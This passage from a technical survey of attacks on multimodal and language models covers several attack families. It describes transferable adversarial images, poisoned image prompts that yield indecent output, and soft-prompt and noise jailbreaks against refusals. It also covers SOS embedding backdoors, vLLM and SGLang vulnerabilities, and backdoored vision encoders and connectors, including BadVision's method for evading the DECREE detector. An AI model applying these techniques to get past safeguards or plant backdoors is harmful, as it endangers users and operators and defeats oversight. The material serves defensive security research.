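Here g and g′ are the summary vectors of the altered image and the target, and λ sets the weight of the local part. For the local part, the attack sorts each image's patch vectors into ten groups of similar vectors and averages each group, giving aᵢ for the altered image and bⱼ for the target. Pᵢⱼ determines how strongly group i should match group j. The attack computes these values by optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move quantities from one set of places to another.

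Ordinary optimal transport has to match every group, so it might force an area of empty sky to resemble part of a dog. IAU-FOA gives less weight to groups that match badly. It also varies the brightness and colour balance of the altered image during optimization, so that the effect does not depend on one exact rendering. On six commercial models, leaving out these variations lowered the average ASR from 85.5% to 67.5%, and leaving out the local part lowered it to 69.2%.

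All three papers measure success in much the same way. The attacked model writes a short description of the altered image and another of the target image, and a second model rates their similarity from 0 to 1. The tests of FRA-Attack and IAU-FOA use GPT-4o as this judge, and for IAU-FOA a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success. According to the instructions reproduced by Wang and colleagues, the judge should give most weight to whether both texts concern the same main subject and ignore fine details. A success therefore means roughly that the model named the target's subject, not that it gave a caption the attacker chose. The standard still excludes most chance matches, since the weakest attacks in the comparison had success rates close to 0%.

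In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested each of five recent commercial models on 1,000 pairs of source and target images, with a budget of 16.

| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
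| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The GPT models resisted all three attacks better than the other two did, but their average advantage shrank from more than 30 percentage points against the older attacks to about 20 against IAU-FOA.

All three teams also ran earlier attacks on GPT-5.4, and their results for these agree closely. This makes it less of a concern that each team tested its own method.

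| Attack on GPT-5.4 | Yuan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4% | 23.0% | 21.9% |
| FOA-Attack | 27.3% | 27.6% | 29.6% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| MPCAttack | not tested | 38.3% | 39.0% |
| The team's own attack | 44.5% | 60.8% | 67.2% |

The measurement therefore seems reproducible, although the second and third teams share a member. Results from small samples are less reliable. IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on the same six commercial models with 100 image pairs but 75.0% with 1,000.

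Asking a model to reason before it answers does little to stop these attacks. Yuan and colleagues tested FRA-Attack on three models with and without extended reasoning. Its attack success rate went from 44.5% without reasoning to 46.1% with it on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. The model reasons from the encoder's output, which the attack has already altered.

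Simple image processing gives limited protection. In the 100-pair test, JPEG compression reduced IAU-FOA's ASR from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the most effective of six methods, a neural network meant to restore the clean image, reduced it to 58.7%. Compression worked much better against the 2023 illusions, cutting their success rate on ImageBind from 100% to 5%. When Zhang and colleagues included an approximation of JPEG in the optimization, the success rate rose to 88%.

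The tests were also limited to source images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the models had to give a single description of at most 20 or 25 words. A user who asked follow-up questions might notice that something was wrong.

### Dependence on CLIP-like encoders

Every attack in the second table uses CLIP encoders as surrogates, so its success on other models depends on how closely their encoders resemble CLIP. The illusions depend on this resemblance heavily. Images computed on a transformer version of CLIP worked every time on ImageBind, which also uses a transformer, but only 1% of the time on AudioCLIP, which uses an older type of network called a ResNet. Images computed on a ResNet version of CLIP worked 88% of the time on AudioCLIP and never on ImageBind. Optimizing against both versions together raised success to 100% on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP. However, the AudioCLIP model in these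 tests was only partly trained and still close to CLIP, and the illusions did not transfer to the fully trained version.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked Titan, a commercial embedding model from Amazon whose design is secret. Only 3% of their images worked at first. They then refined the images by querying Titan repeatedly, which raised the success rate to 42% and cost about $108 per 100 images.

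The attacks of 2026 transfer more widely. Yuan and colleagues used only three CLIP encoders as surrogates, yet FRA-Attack succeeded on 57 to 87% of images for five of six open models, whose encoders come from several families. On the sixth, Google's Gemma 3, it succeeded on only 28%. Part of that figure may be noise, because attacks that scored 0 to 2% on the other open models scored 9 to 16% on Gemma. The encoder's family does not explain the lower rate, since Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL both use SigLIP-type encoders, which are closely related to CLIP, and FRA-Attack succeeded on about 80% of images for the two Qwen3-VL models.

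Attacks work much better with several surrogates. FRA-Attack's ASR fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash when it used one CLIP encoder instead of three. Adding encoders of other types may matter less. When Jia and colleagues ran M-Attack with all five of their surrogates, it did no better on GPT-5.4 than it had with three CLIP encoders in the earlier study. The encoders inside the commercial models are unknown. They may derive from CLIP, or different encoders trained on similar pictures may come to represent the same objects in similar ways.

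### Misdescription and harmful compliance

These results are consistent with the finding that image jailbreaks do not transfer, because the two kinds of attack have different goals. Jain and colleagues sort the 65 attack studies in their survey by the attacker's goal. Twenty concern integrity (making the model give a wrong answer) and 21 concern safety (making it produce content it should refuse). The attacks of 2026 target integrity, while the failed image jailbreaks target safety.

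An attack that causes a misdescription can leave the language model's behavior unchanged, because the model still describes the image that the encoder's output represents. The target is also a real picture, which any competent encoder should represent recognizably, so different encoders guide the attacker's search in similar ways. A jailbreak image in the experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues had to make the language model stop refusing harmful requests, and no target picture guided the search, so the optimizer could settle on a pattern that had no effect on other models. Gupta and colleagues attribute these failures to differences between models' internal vectors, which seem to be a much smaller obstacle when the attacker aims for the embedding of a real picture.

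*Jailbreak in Pieces* falls between the two because it sought harmful compliance but worked by making the encoder output an embedding that represented a prohibited object. It also did not test transfer in the same sense, because the attackers had access to the encoder.

An embedding that misrepresents an image can cause harm without a jailbreak. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) altered product photographs so that shopping agents would choose an expensive item when the user had asked for a cheap one. Their method moves the photograph's embedding towards those of inexpensive goods, but it also optimizes the agent's choice directly, so it needs complete surrogate models. With full access to the agent's model, it succeeded in 82% of 200 shopping scenarios on one agent and 79% on another. On three older commercial models, it succeeded in 35 to 41%, compared with 2% for unaltered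 photographs. The test was easier than attacking a real shop would be, because the attacker knew the screen layout and the model made only one choice.

| Study | What counted as success | What the attacker could access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | The model describes the target's subject | Public surrogates | 56–81% on five commercial models |
| Qian and Kang | The agent selects the expensive item | Public surrogates and the screen layout | 35–41% on three commercial models |
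| Shayegani and colleagues | A harmful answer to a vague question | The vision encoder | 60–87% on two open models, with picture targets |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | A harmful and helpful answer to a harmful request | Other complete vision-language models | Little or no transfer, except between very similar models |

The high rates for commercial models therefore do not show that an altered image can make these models answer harmful requests. An attacker could hide a prohibited picture and ask a vague question about it, as in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, but a model that refuses to answer when the picture is visible should also tend to refuse when it is hidden.

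### Altered pictures as prompts for image generators

An image prompt adapter lets a user guide an image generator with a picture as well as words, for example to copy the style of a painting. An encoder, usually a public version of CLIP, turns the picture into an embedding, which a small network passes to the generator through extra attention layers. A weight factor controls how closely the output follows the picture.

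Chen, Dong and Xie (2025), in *Mind the Trojan Horse*, describe an attack on these systems through unwitting users. The attacker alters a harmless picture so that its embedding matches that of a sexual image, then posts it on the web. A user who downloads the picture and uses it as a prompt receives an indecent image. The attacker aims to damage the provider's reputation, since users who see nothing wrong with their prompt may blame the service.

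The attacker needs only the image encoder. With a budget of 8 and a weight factor of 1.0, the highest tested, altered paintings made five text-to-image systems produce output that a safety classifier flagged in 77 to 96% of cases, compared with 4 to 7% for the unaltered paintings. A separate detector found nudity in 54 to 81% of the outputs, compared with at most 2% for the unaltered paintings. In a virtual fitting room, which shows a customer wearing a chosen garment, altered photographs of clothing led to flagged images in 83% of cases and nudity in 56%, even though the system also processes the garment through another module that the attacker could not access.

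A filter on the output can block many of these pictures, but the innocent user still gets a refusal instead of the picture they wanted. Chen and colleagues also tested methods that suppress sexual content inside the generator. These reduced nudity but did not restore the style of the original painting, because the embedding no longer represented that painting. A filter that compares embeddings could detect many of the altered pictures, and an encoder trained to resist small changes recovered some of the intended content.

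The attack's success also depended on how closely the generator followed its picture prompt. At a weight factor of 0.25, an openly sexual picture and the altered paintings each led to flagged output in at most 22% of cases. At 1.0, the openly sexual picture led to flagged output almost every time. Developers want adapters that follow prompts more faithfully, but such adapters also follow altered pictures more faithfully.

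## Soft prompts and embeddings supplied directly to a language model

An attacker who can supply vectors directly to a language model can choose every number in them, whereas one who alters an image is limited to the vectors that the encoder and connector can produce. In tests on open models, directly supplied vectors have overcome refusals more often on average than optimized text, with much less computation. They add little for someone who already controls the model's weights, but they matter when the attacker can send vectors to a model that someone else runs.

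### Training a soft prompt

With the language model frozen, the maker of a soft prompt appends a few extra vectors e to the embeddings of an input x and measures how improbable the target output y is:

loss(e) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, e, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the target. If the target has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is about 3.0, and it falls to 0 as both probabilities approach 1. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, the study that established this as an attack, changed the vectors at each step t by the rule

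eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − α · sign(∇loss(eₜ)).

Here α is the step size, ∇loss is the gradient of the loss, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every number changes by the same amount. Developers use much the same procedure on many examples to adapt a model to a task with little compute.

Token-level attacks such as GCG cannot change a prompt's embeddings in small steps, because each token's embedding must be a row of the token embedding table. A 20-token string with a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 640,000 possible single-token changes, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which would help. GCG therefore has to run the model on many candidates, sometimes thousands for one prompt. A soft prompt attack avoids this search by adjusting all the prompt's vectors at once in small steps, but the resulting vectors cannot be typed into a chat window.

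### Attacks on refusals

Schwinn's team attacked four open models of 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral. They usually targeted only the opening of a compliant answer, and the model wrote the rest. The attack took nine steps on average to produce this opening, and the researchers estimated that it was four orders of magnitude faster than comparable word-level attacks.

A single soft prompt trained on 130 harmful requests for 90 steps avoided a refusal on 93.6% of the remaining requests in the collection. Fine-tuning Llama 2 to remove its safety training reached 88.8% after 50 steps. The soft prompt matched the fine-tuning result after 30 steps, used a quarter of the memory and needed no examples of harmful answers.

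The team measured these rates by checking answers for refusal phrases such as "Sorry", so an evasive or useless answer could count as a success. The answers to attacked prompts scored higher for toxicity on three of the four models, but the team did not check whether they were correct. *Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the attack on six models and used classifiers to judge whole answers for harm and relevance. The attack's average success rate was 56.9% by this measure, and its rate on Llama 2 fell from nearly 100% to 74%. The optimization controls how the answer begins, but the rest of the answer can still depart from the request.

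In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) compared soft prompts with other attacks on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection. They also tried a simpler attack that adds random noise to the request's embeddings and repeats with new noise until the model gives an unsafe answer. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each method obtained at least one unsafe answer. "Internal edit" is the most successful of three methods that change the model's internal vectors or weights.

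| Model | No attack | Optimized text | Soft prompt | Internal edit | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 44 | 58 | 92 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 78 | 95 | 94 | 100 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 65 | 75 | 96 | 100 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56 | 77 | 88 | 93 | 100 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97 | 92 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 | 95 | 70 | 89 | 100 |
| Average | 48 | 75 | 81 | 94 | 100 |

The last column somewhat overstates how well noise works. SmolLM3 and Mistral answered almost every request without an attack. On Qwen2.5, noise succeeded on 93 requests within 20 tries, the limit for the other methods, and needed up to 160 for the remaining seven. Some of the requests that only noise unlocked were also fairly mild, such as one for a bot that recommends investments. But the result for Llama-3.1 is hard to dismiss, because the 8% figure without an attack was also based on up to 20 tries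 per request. Noise usually produced the first unsafe answer within a minute on one graphics processor.

The models still interpreted the request correctly, even though the noise was sometimes more than twice as large as the embeddings it altered. Yuan's team found a possible reason by gradually changing the embeddings of harmful requests. The model refused at first, then gave harmful answers, and finally drifted to other subjects. Apparently, a model can still recognize a topic when the embedding is too far from the familiar one for its refusal training to work. This fits the finding that safety training covers little of the space between tokens.

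Schwinn and colleagues avoided changing the request's own vectors because they expected this to reduce the quality of the text. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attack that optimizes those vectors without adding new ones, and reports that the request keeps its meaning.

### Information that models were supposed to have forgotten

Unlearning is the attempt to remove specific material, such as personal data or a copyrighted book, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Schwinn and colleagues used soft prompts to test a version of Llama 2 that another team had trained to forget Harry Potter. Of 55 questions, the original model answered 19 correctly and the unlearned model answered 2, but the best attack raised the unlearned model's score to 17. The target openings did not contain the answers, so the correct answers had to come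 from the model.

However, the comparison favours the attack, because the original model had one try at each question, while the attack counted a question as solved if the answer appeared in any of several outputs, including text decoded from the model's intermediate layers. Using only the final layer, the best attack solved 25.5% of the questions. Sampling 100 answers to each question with no added vectors solved 27.8%. Knowledge of the books had probably survived, but the soft prompt may not have been needed to find it.

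The team ran a second test with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They trained Llama 2 on this set and then applied two unlearning methods. The attack raised a score for word overlap with the correct answers from less than 0.3 to about 0.5.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, showed that such tests can draw answers from a model that never learned them. They trained soft prompts to produce the answers themselves and counted how many vectors this took. On the TOFU benchmark, the average was about three whether a model had learned the facts, had unlearned them by any of seven methods, or had never seen them, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With more optimization steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

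Chen and colleagues then used strings of random characters. One vector made the model output 150 characters, and ten vectors made it output more than 400. No model could have memorized these strings, so the text was stored in the soft prompt. A string of 150 characters, each drawn from 94 possibilities, contains about 980 bits, well below the roughly 4,500 bits of random text that Kuratov's team stored in one vector for Llama-3.1-8B.

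This rules out the simpler test of whether a soft prompt can make a model recite a forgotten passage, but it does not directly refute the Harry Potter result, because Schwinn's targets left the answers out. An auditor would need to keep the answer out of the target and run the same attack on a model that never learned the material. Easier tests may also be enough. Chen and colleagues got the supposedly forgotten information out of the Harry Potter model by paraphrasing the questions by hand.

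### Vectors planted in downloaded models

Many people download language models from third parties rather than the developer, often because the third party has compressed the model to run on cheaper hardware. In March 2024, one user's compressed copy of Llama 2 had about 248,000 downloads, compared with 1.4 million for the official version. In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) distributed a soft prompt inside a model shared this way.

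The SOS attack first optimizes a vector to produce some hidden behaviour, then stores it in the token embedding table as the entry for a chosen token. That token becomes a backdoor trigger, because the ordinary table look-up inserts the attacker's vector whenever the token appears in a prompt. In Vicuna-7B, this changes one of the table's 32,000 rows. Without the trigger, the model computes exactly what it did before, so tests of its general ability do not detect the backdoor.

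A backdoor vector trained on only ten examples made Vicuna-7B output a fixed sentence in 999 of 1,000 trials. Another vector made Llama 2 answer in the style of a pirate 99 times out of 100, which shows that the output can vary with the question. With a third, Vicuna-7B refused only 4 of 100 harmful requests. A fourth made Mistral reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, word for word in 98 of 100 cases.

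The same technique has legitimate uses. A developer could include a secret token that identifies a stolen copy of the model, or a public token that writers put around copyrighted text to stop the model from using that text.

A user who has the official model can find the altered row by comparing the two tables. This is harder if the third party has also compressed the model, because compression can change every row slightly.

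*Embedding Poisoning* describes a different method, which leaves the embedding table intact and uses code supplied with the model to change the vectors after the look-up. The attacker prepares changes for a list of harmful requests in advance. When a user types one of these requests, the code alters a single number in the embeddings of the request's most harmful word. Across 150 requests and six open models, the attacker found a working change for 96.4% of requests on average, after about 42 tries per request. The success rate fell to 77.7% when the models always chose the most probable next token, and to 77.2% after additional safety training. The effect of this training varied by model. It reduced success from 99% to 45% on Llama-3.1, but hardly at all on Mistral.

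The practical danger is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the code can act only on requests that the attacker has anticipated, and the person who receives the harmful answer must have asked for it. Such answers could still embarrass a company that offers the model to the public, but an attacker whose code runs on the company's server can do worse things than change an embedding. Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing each file's digital fingerprint with that of the official release and scanning for code that intercepts the embedding step. They also suggest replacing each vector with its nearest token embedding, which should undo small changes, but they did not test this.

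### Whether fine-tuning makes these attacks redundant

A soft prompt adds little for people who want harmful answers from their own copy of a model, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. In the comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the soft prompt beat fine-tuning by only about five percentage points. In the tests by Dubey and colleagues, two of the three methods that edit the model's internals succeeded more often than soft prompts did, and Mistral-7B needed no attack. Soft prompts take less computing power, which helps people with modest hardware but does not give them a new ability.

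The argument fails when the attacker cannot change the weights. A customer of a hosted service that accepts embeddings can compute a soft prompt on a public copy of the model and submit it. The customer has to know which model the service runs, because Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts computed for one model mostly had no effect on others with vectors of the same size. Adding noise requires only the token embedding table, which the customer uses to convert the request into vectors before altering them. Dubey and colleagues tested local copies, not hosted services. An attack on a service would be most useful where the service offers something the customer lacks, such as private data, connected tools or the hardware to run a very large model.

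It also fails when the attacker and the user are different people. Someone who publishes a complete model could plant a backdoor by fine-tuning it, but this risks changing the model's ordinary behaviour, which SOS leaves unchanged. If people exchange only soft prompt files, the way they exchange low-rank adapters, the attacker controls only the vectors.

Auditors use soft prompts to learn how a model behaves under the worst conditions. These attacks are a demanding test because they need few resources and have few restrictions. If a thorough attack fails to obtain harmful answers, that is good evidence that the model's safeguards are robust. A successful attack shows that the model's refusals can fail, but the auditor still has to establish whether the harmful content came from the model or from the soft prompt's vectors.

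### Serving software that accepts embeddings

vLLM accepts prompt embeddings when the --enable-prompt-embeds flag is set. In its chat interface, a request can place them even in the system message, which normally holds the operator's instructions. In its older completions interface, the caller has to supply the whole conversation, including the markers that separate speakers, and can send all of it as vectors. A program that checks prompts for forged markers or instructions would then have no text to examine.

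The documentation advises enabling the flag only for trusted users because an array of the wrong shape could crash the server, not because of what a valid array might make the model do.

A more serious flaw of this kind became public in November 2025. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, vLLM did not sufficiently check the arrays that users submitted as prompt embeddings. The problem concerned sparse arrays, which save space by listing only certain entries and their positions. If a listed position lay outside the array, the server could write to the wrong part of its memory when it expanded the array to full size. This could crash the server and might let the sender run code on it. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 until the first fix in 0.11.1.

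OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* gives the same score but is inconsistent about who could exploit the flaw. Its text describes access without a login, while its score is based on an attacker with low-level privileges.

An attacker exploits this flaw with a malformed array, which a correct check can reject regardless of what the embeddings mean or which model the server runs. The same check would not stop a soft prompt that keeps a model from refusing, because that prompt is a well-formed array of ordinary numbers. Making the model resist soft prompts would not prevent a malformed array from crashing the server either. Restricting the feature to trusted users reduces both risks.

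The first fix was incomplete. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) explains that version 0.11.1 only disabled prompt embeddings by default, so servers that enabled them could still crash. PyTorch, which reads the arrays, leaves the relevant checks off to save time, and vLLM began requiring them in version 0.13.0. The remaining problem later received its own identifier, NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026).

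NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) reports that the repaired check still had a flaw, with a severity of 6.3. PyTorch's setting for the check applies to the whole program, so several embeddings processed at the same time could interfere with one another and let an invalid array through. OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) describes a different error, with a severity of 7.1, in which a request containing only embeddings shut down the whole server if the model used a particular method of encoding positions.

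GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) reports a similar problem in vLLM, which users could crash by sending image embeddings of the wrong shape, even if the model was not meant to accept image embeddings. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019*, vLLM checked how many dimensions an array had but not their sizes.

| Flaw | Made public | Possible effect | Affected versions of vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62164 | November 2025 | Crash, possibly running the attacker's code | 0.10.2 until 0.11.1 |
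| CVE-2025-62372 | November 2025 | Crash | From 0.5.5 |
| CVE-2026-56340 | June 2026 | Crash, possibly memory corruption | 0.10.2 until 0.13.0, with prompt embeddings on |
| CVE-2026-55514 | July 2026 | Crash | 0.12.0 until 0.24.0 |
| CVE-2026-73557 | August 2026 | An invalid array passes the check | 0.20.2rc0 until 0.26.0, with prompt embeddings on |

In March 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned of a similar flaw in SGLang, which, like vLLM, runs language models. SGLang can run the encoder and the language model on separate machines, and the component that connects them read incoming data in Python's pickle format. Pickle data can contain instructions that the computer carries out while loading it, so anyone who could reach the right network port could run code on the server without logging in. SGLang fixed the flaw in version 0.5.10, and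 CERT/CC advises operators to keep these connections off untrusted networks.

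## Backdoored encoders and connectors

The SOS attack reaches only people who download one altered language model. A backdoor in a vision encoder can spread further, because developers build many products on the same few public encoders and often leave their weights unchanged. A developer who trains everything else on clean data still inherits the backdoor. Connectors can also carry backdoors, and they are far smaller than encoders and take less compute to alter. The same is true of retrievers, low-rank adapters and the networks that convert one model's KV cache for another.

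### How later classifiers inherit a backdoor

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) was an early demonstration of an attack on image classifiers through a backdoored encoder. Developers often build these classifiers by downloading an encoder that someone else trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, then using a few labelled examples of their own to train a small classifier on its embeddings. The attacker alters only the encoder and never sees the developer's data. The attacker could be the encoder's original publisher or a third party who republishes a modified copy.

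The attacker starts from a clean encoder E and fine-tunes a copy, E′. This takes a trigger, such as a white square in one corner, a set of ordinary unlabelled images x, and a reference image r from the class that the attacker wants triggered images to fall into, for example a photograph of a truck. With T(x) for the image x with the trigger added, the training minimizes

L = −mean cos(E′(T(x)), E′(r)) − λ₁ cos(E′(r), E(r)) − λ₂ mean cos(E′(x), E(x)).

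The λ's are weights, both set to 1 in the main tests. Minimizing the expression moves the embedding of every triggered image towards the truck's. It also keeps the embeddings of the truck and of ordinary images where the clean encoder put them. A classifier trained later on E′ learns to label that region "truck", so it gives that label to any image with a white square in the corner.

Removing any of these terms weakens the attack. On a standard set of everyday objects, the complete attack succeeded on 99.7% of triggered images. Without the term that attracts triggered images to the truck, it succeeded on 9%. Without the term that holds the truck in place, it succeeded on 59%, because the classifier could mislabel the truck itself. Removing the term for ordinary images lowered the success rate to 9% and also cut the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 76% to 50%, which a developer would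 notice.

The complete attack usually changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. A single encoder could also carry separate triggers for traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects, with success rates of 93 to 100%.

Jia and colleagues then altered OpenAI's CLIP without access to its training data, using a public set of small photographs instead. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing each image's embedding with the embeddings of written labels. When used this way, the altered encoder gave the attacker's label to at least 99.8% of triggered images in each of three tests. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.8 percentage points, from 94.6% to 92.8%.

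The attack depends on how the later classifier labels the reference image, which the attacker cannot check. Two other truck photographs gave success rates of only 12% and 0.2% because the classifier did not recognize them as trucks. Using all three photographs restored the rate to 99%, so an attacker can reduce the risk of failure by adding a few reference images.

Two existing detectors missed the backdoor. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each of a classifier's labels and looks for an abnormal one, usually one much smaller than the others. It reports a backdoor if its anomaly score is above 2, but three backdoored classifiers scored between 1.3 and 1.9. MNTD, which trains a network to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

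### Searching an encoder for a trigger

Scanning a classifier may miss a backdoor in its encoder if the classifier's labels don't include the attacker's target. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, planted a backdoor whose target was a picture of the digit one. Neural Cleanse detected it in a classifier for house numbers, with a score of 2.18, but gave scores of only 1.23 and 1.49 to classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs that used the same encoder. A scan may miss a backdoor even when the labels include the target, since Jia and colleagues obtained a score of only 1.34 for house numbers.

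DECREE, the detector that Feng's team developed, examines the encoder directly and needs no labels. It relies on the fact that, as a side effect of the attack, a backdoored encoder gives almost the same embedding to every image that contains the trigger. When the researchers added the trigger to 1,024 random images, the average cosine similarity among their embeddings rose from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

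A defender does not know the trigger, so DECREE searches for the smallest one that makes the embeddings collapse together in this way. It optimizes a pattern t and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

The search minimizes the sum of the mask's values while keeping the average similarity of the altered images above a threshold. A solution exists for any encoder, because a pattern that covers the whole image makes all images identical, but the mask needed is small for a backdoored encoder and large for a clean one. DECREE divides the size of the trigger it finds by the largest possible size and treats a result below 0.1 as a sign of a backdoor.

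Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders with three types of backdoor attack and report consistently high detection accuracy, including for versions of CLIP, even without access to the encoder's training data. DECREE needs much less computation than MNTD, which would need 2,048 backdoored encoders as training examples. Feng's team says it takes 48 hours to make one by contrastive learning, a common way of training encoders, so making all of them would take a single machine about 11 years. However, DECREE was designed for fixed triggers that work on any image, and attackers can train an encoder to pass its test.

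### BadVision

A vision-language model is harder for an attacker to control than a classifier. A classifier typically uses a summary vector of, say, 512 numbers, whereas LLaVA-1.5 takes 589,824 (576 × 1,024) from its encoder. The attacker also wants the model to describe a false scene in detail. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, first tried two older attacks that only add poisoned examples to the training data. These raised the similarity between triggered images and the target by at most about 0.03.

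BadVision designs the trigger before it alters the encoder. With the clean encoder frozen, it optimizes one faint perturbation, with a budget of 8, that moves the embeddings of many different pictures towards that of a chosen target. It then keeps this trigger fixed and fine-tunes the encoder so that the embeddings match the target's. The encoder's weights need to change less because the trigger has already moved the embeddings closer. The attacker needs 5,000 ordinary images and no knowledge of the products that will use the encoder.

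The researchers tested BadVision on 10,000 images from five collections and counted a success when the model's caption contained the target's main subject, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The attack succeeded on all images with LLaVA-1.5 and on 98 to 99% with MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder. A universal perturbation without a backdoor succeeded on only 10 to 53% of images with LLaVA and on at most 3% with MiniGPT-4. BadEncoder worked about as well as BadVision on MiniGPT-4's encoder but failed on LLaVA's, where it also ruined the model's answers about clean images.

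On clean images, LLaVA with the BadVision encoder lost only 1.4 points on average across eight benchmarks. On triggered images, its scores were 77.6% lower on average. Much of the remaining accuracy came from guessing. The model answered 54% of yes-or-no questions correctly, which is close to chance, but only 15% of open-ended ones.

The false answers can stay consistent over a conversation because the language model receives embeddings that resemble a complete scene. In one example, a user asked whether a driver could keep going at the same speed. The clean model said no because there was a red light ahead. With the trigger, the model described a tree-lined road and said the driver could continue.

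LLaVA's 13-billion-parameter version inherited the backdoor without any further work by the attacker, and the success rate was again 100%. The attack took eight hours and 27 gigabytes of graphics memory.

DECREE detected BadEncoder's backdoors in both vision encoders but missed BadVision's. It flags encoders with values below 0.1, but BadVision's altered CLIP encoder scored 0.220, almost the same as the clean version's 0.223, and MiniGPT-4's altered encoder scored 0.498. BadVision evades detection by including a search similar to DECREE's in its own training. It repeatedly looks for a perturbation that makes the embeddings collapse together but differs from the real trigger, then trains the encoder to respond to this decoy as the clean encoder would. When Liu and Zhang left out this step, the value for CLIP fell to 0.051. With random decoys it was 0.093, still below the threshold.

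Passing DECREE's test is therefore weak evidence that an encoder is clean, at least if the attacker knew about the test. BadVision's training targeted this type of search, so the result doesn't show that BadVision would evade a detector that uses another property of the encoder.

A simpler version of the attack has no target picture and is meant only to make triggered images unintelligible. It took two hours and reduced LLaVA's scores almost to zero on five benchmarks. Its DECREE value was 0.157, closer to the threshold but still above it. This version may be enough for an attacker who only wants a driving system or a robot to fail.

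### A backdoor in the connector

LLaVA-1.5's connector has two weight matrices, which contain

1,024 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 4,096 = 20,971,520

weights. This is about 0.3% of the size of a language model with 7 billion weights, and at 16 bits per weight it makes a file of 42 megabytes. Everything that the language model receives from a picture passes through these matrices.

Wang and colleagues started with a single sample, such as one photograph, and made 49 variants of it by cropping, flipping, blurring, changing the colours and similar operations. They then trained the connector, with the encoder and language model frozen, until all 50 samples produced the sentence "This is a backdoor". To preserve the connector's ordinary behaviour, they also trained it on 450 clean samples with normal captions and added two penalties, which kept its weights and its outputs on the clean samples close to those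 of the original connector. The variants were essential, since training on the original sample alone left the error at about 2.4 after 16 passes, compared with 0.008 when the variants were included.

After training, the samples' vectors lie close together in the space of the connector's outputs. The attacker averages them and rescales the average to their typical length, which gives a target vector c. To use the backdoor, the attacker takes another input x and looks for a small change δ such that

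C′(E(x + δ)) ≈ c,

where C′ is the poisoned connector. This requires gradients only from the encoder and the connector. The input must also come with the text prompt used during poisoning, so a picture left on a web page would work only if a user happened to ask a suitable question.

The input that activates the backdoor can be of a different modality from the poisoned sample. PandaGPT and NExT-GPT use ImageBind, the shared-space encoder that adversarial illusions also target. An attacker can therefore poison the connector with a photograph and later activate the backdoor with a sound, which is useful if the finished product does not accept images. In PandaGPT, optimization raised the average similarity of such cross-modal inputs to the attacker's target from between 0.19 and 0.47 to at least 0.95.

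The table shows how often each altered input produced the complete sentence. For each combination, Wang and colleagues report their best result within a budget of 32 for images and 0.1 for the other inputs.

| Model | Poisoned with | Activated by image | Activated by sound | Activated by text embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | Image | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| PandaGPT | Sound | 74.5% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
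| PandaGPT | Text | 92.5% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| NExT-GPT | Image | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| NExT-GPT | Sound | 96.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| NExT-GPT | Text | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| ChatBridge | Image | 100% | 61.0% | not applicable |
| ChatBridge | Sound | 89.0% | 100% | not applicable |

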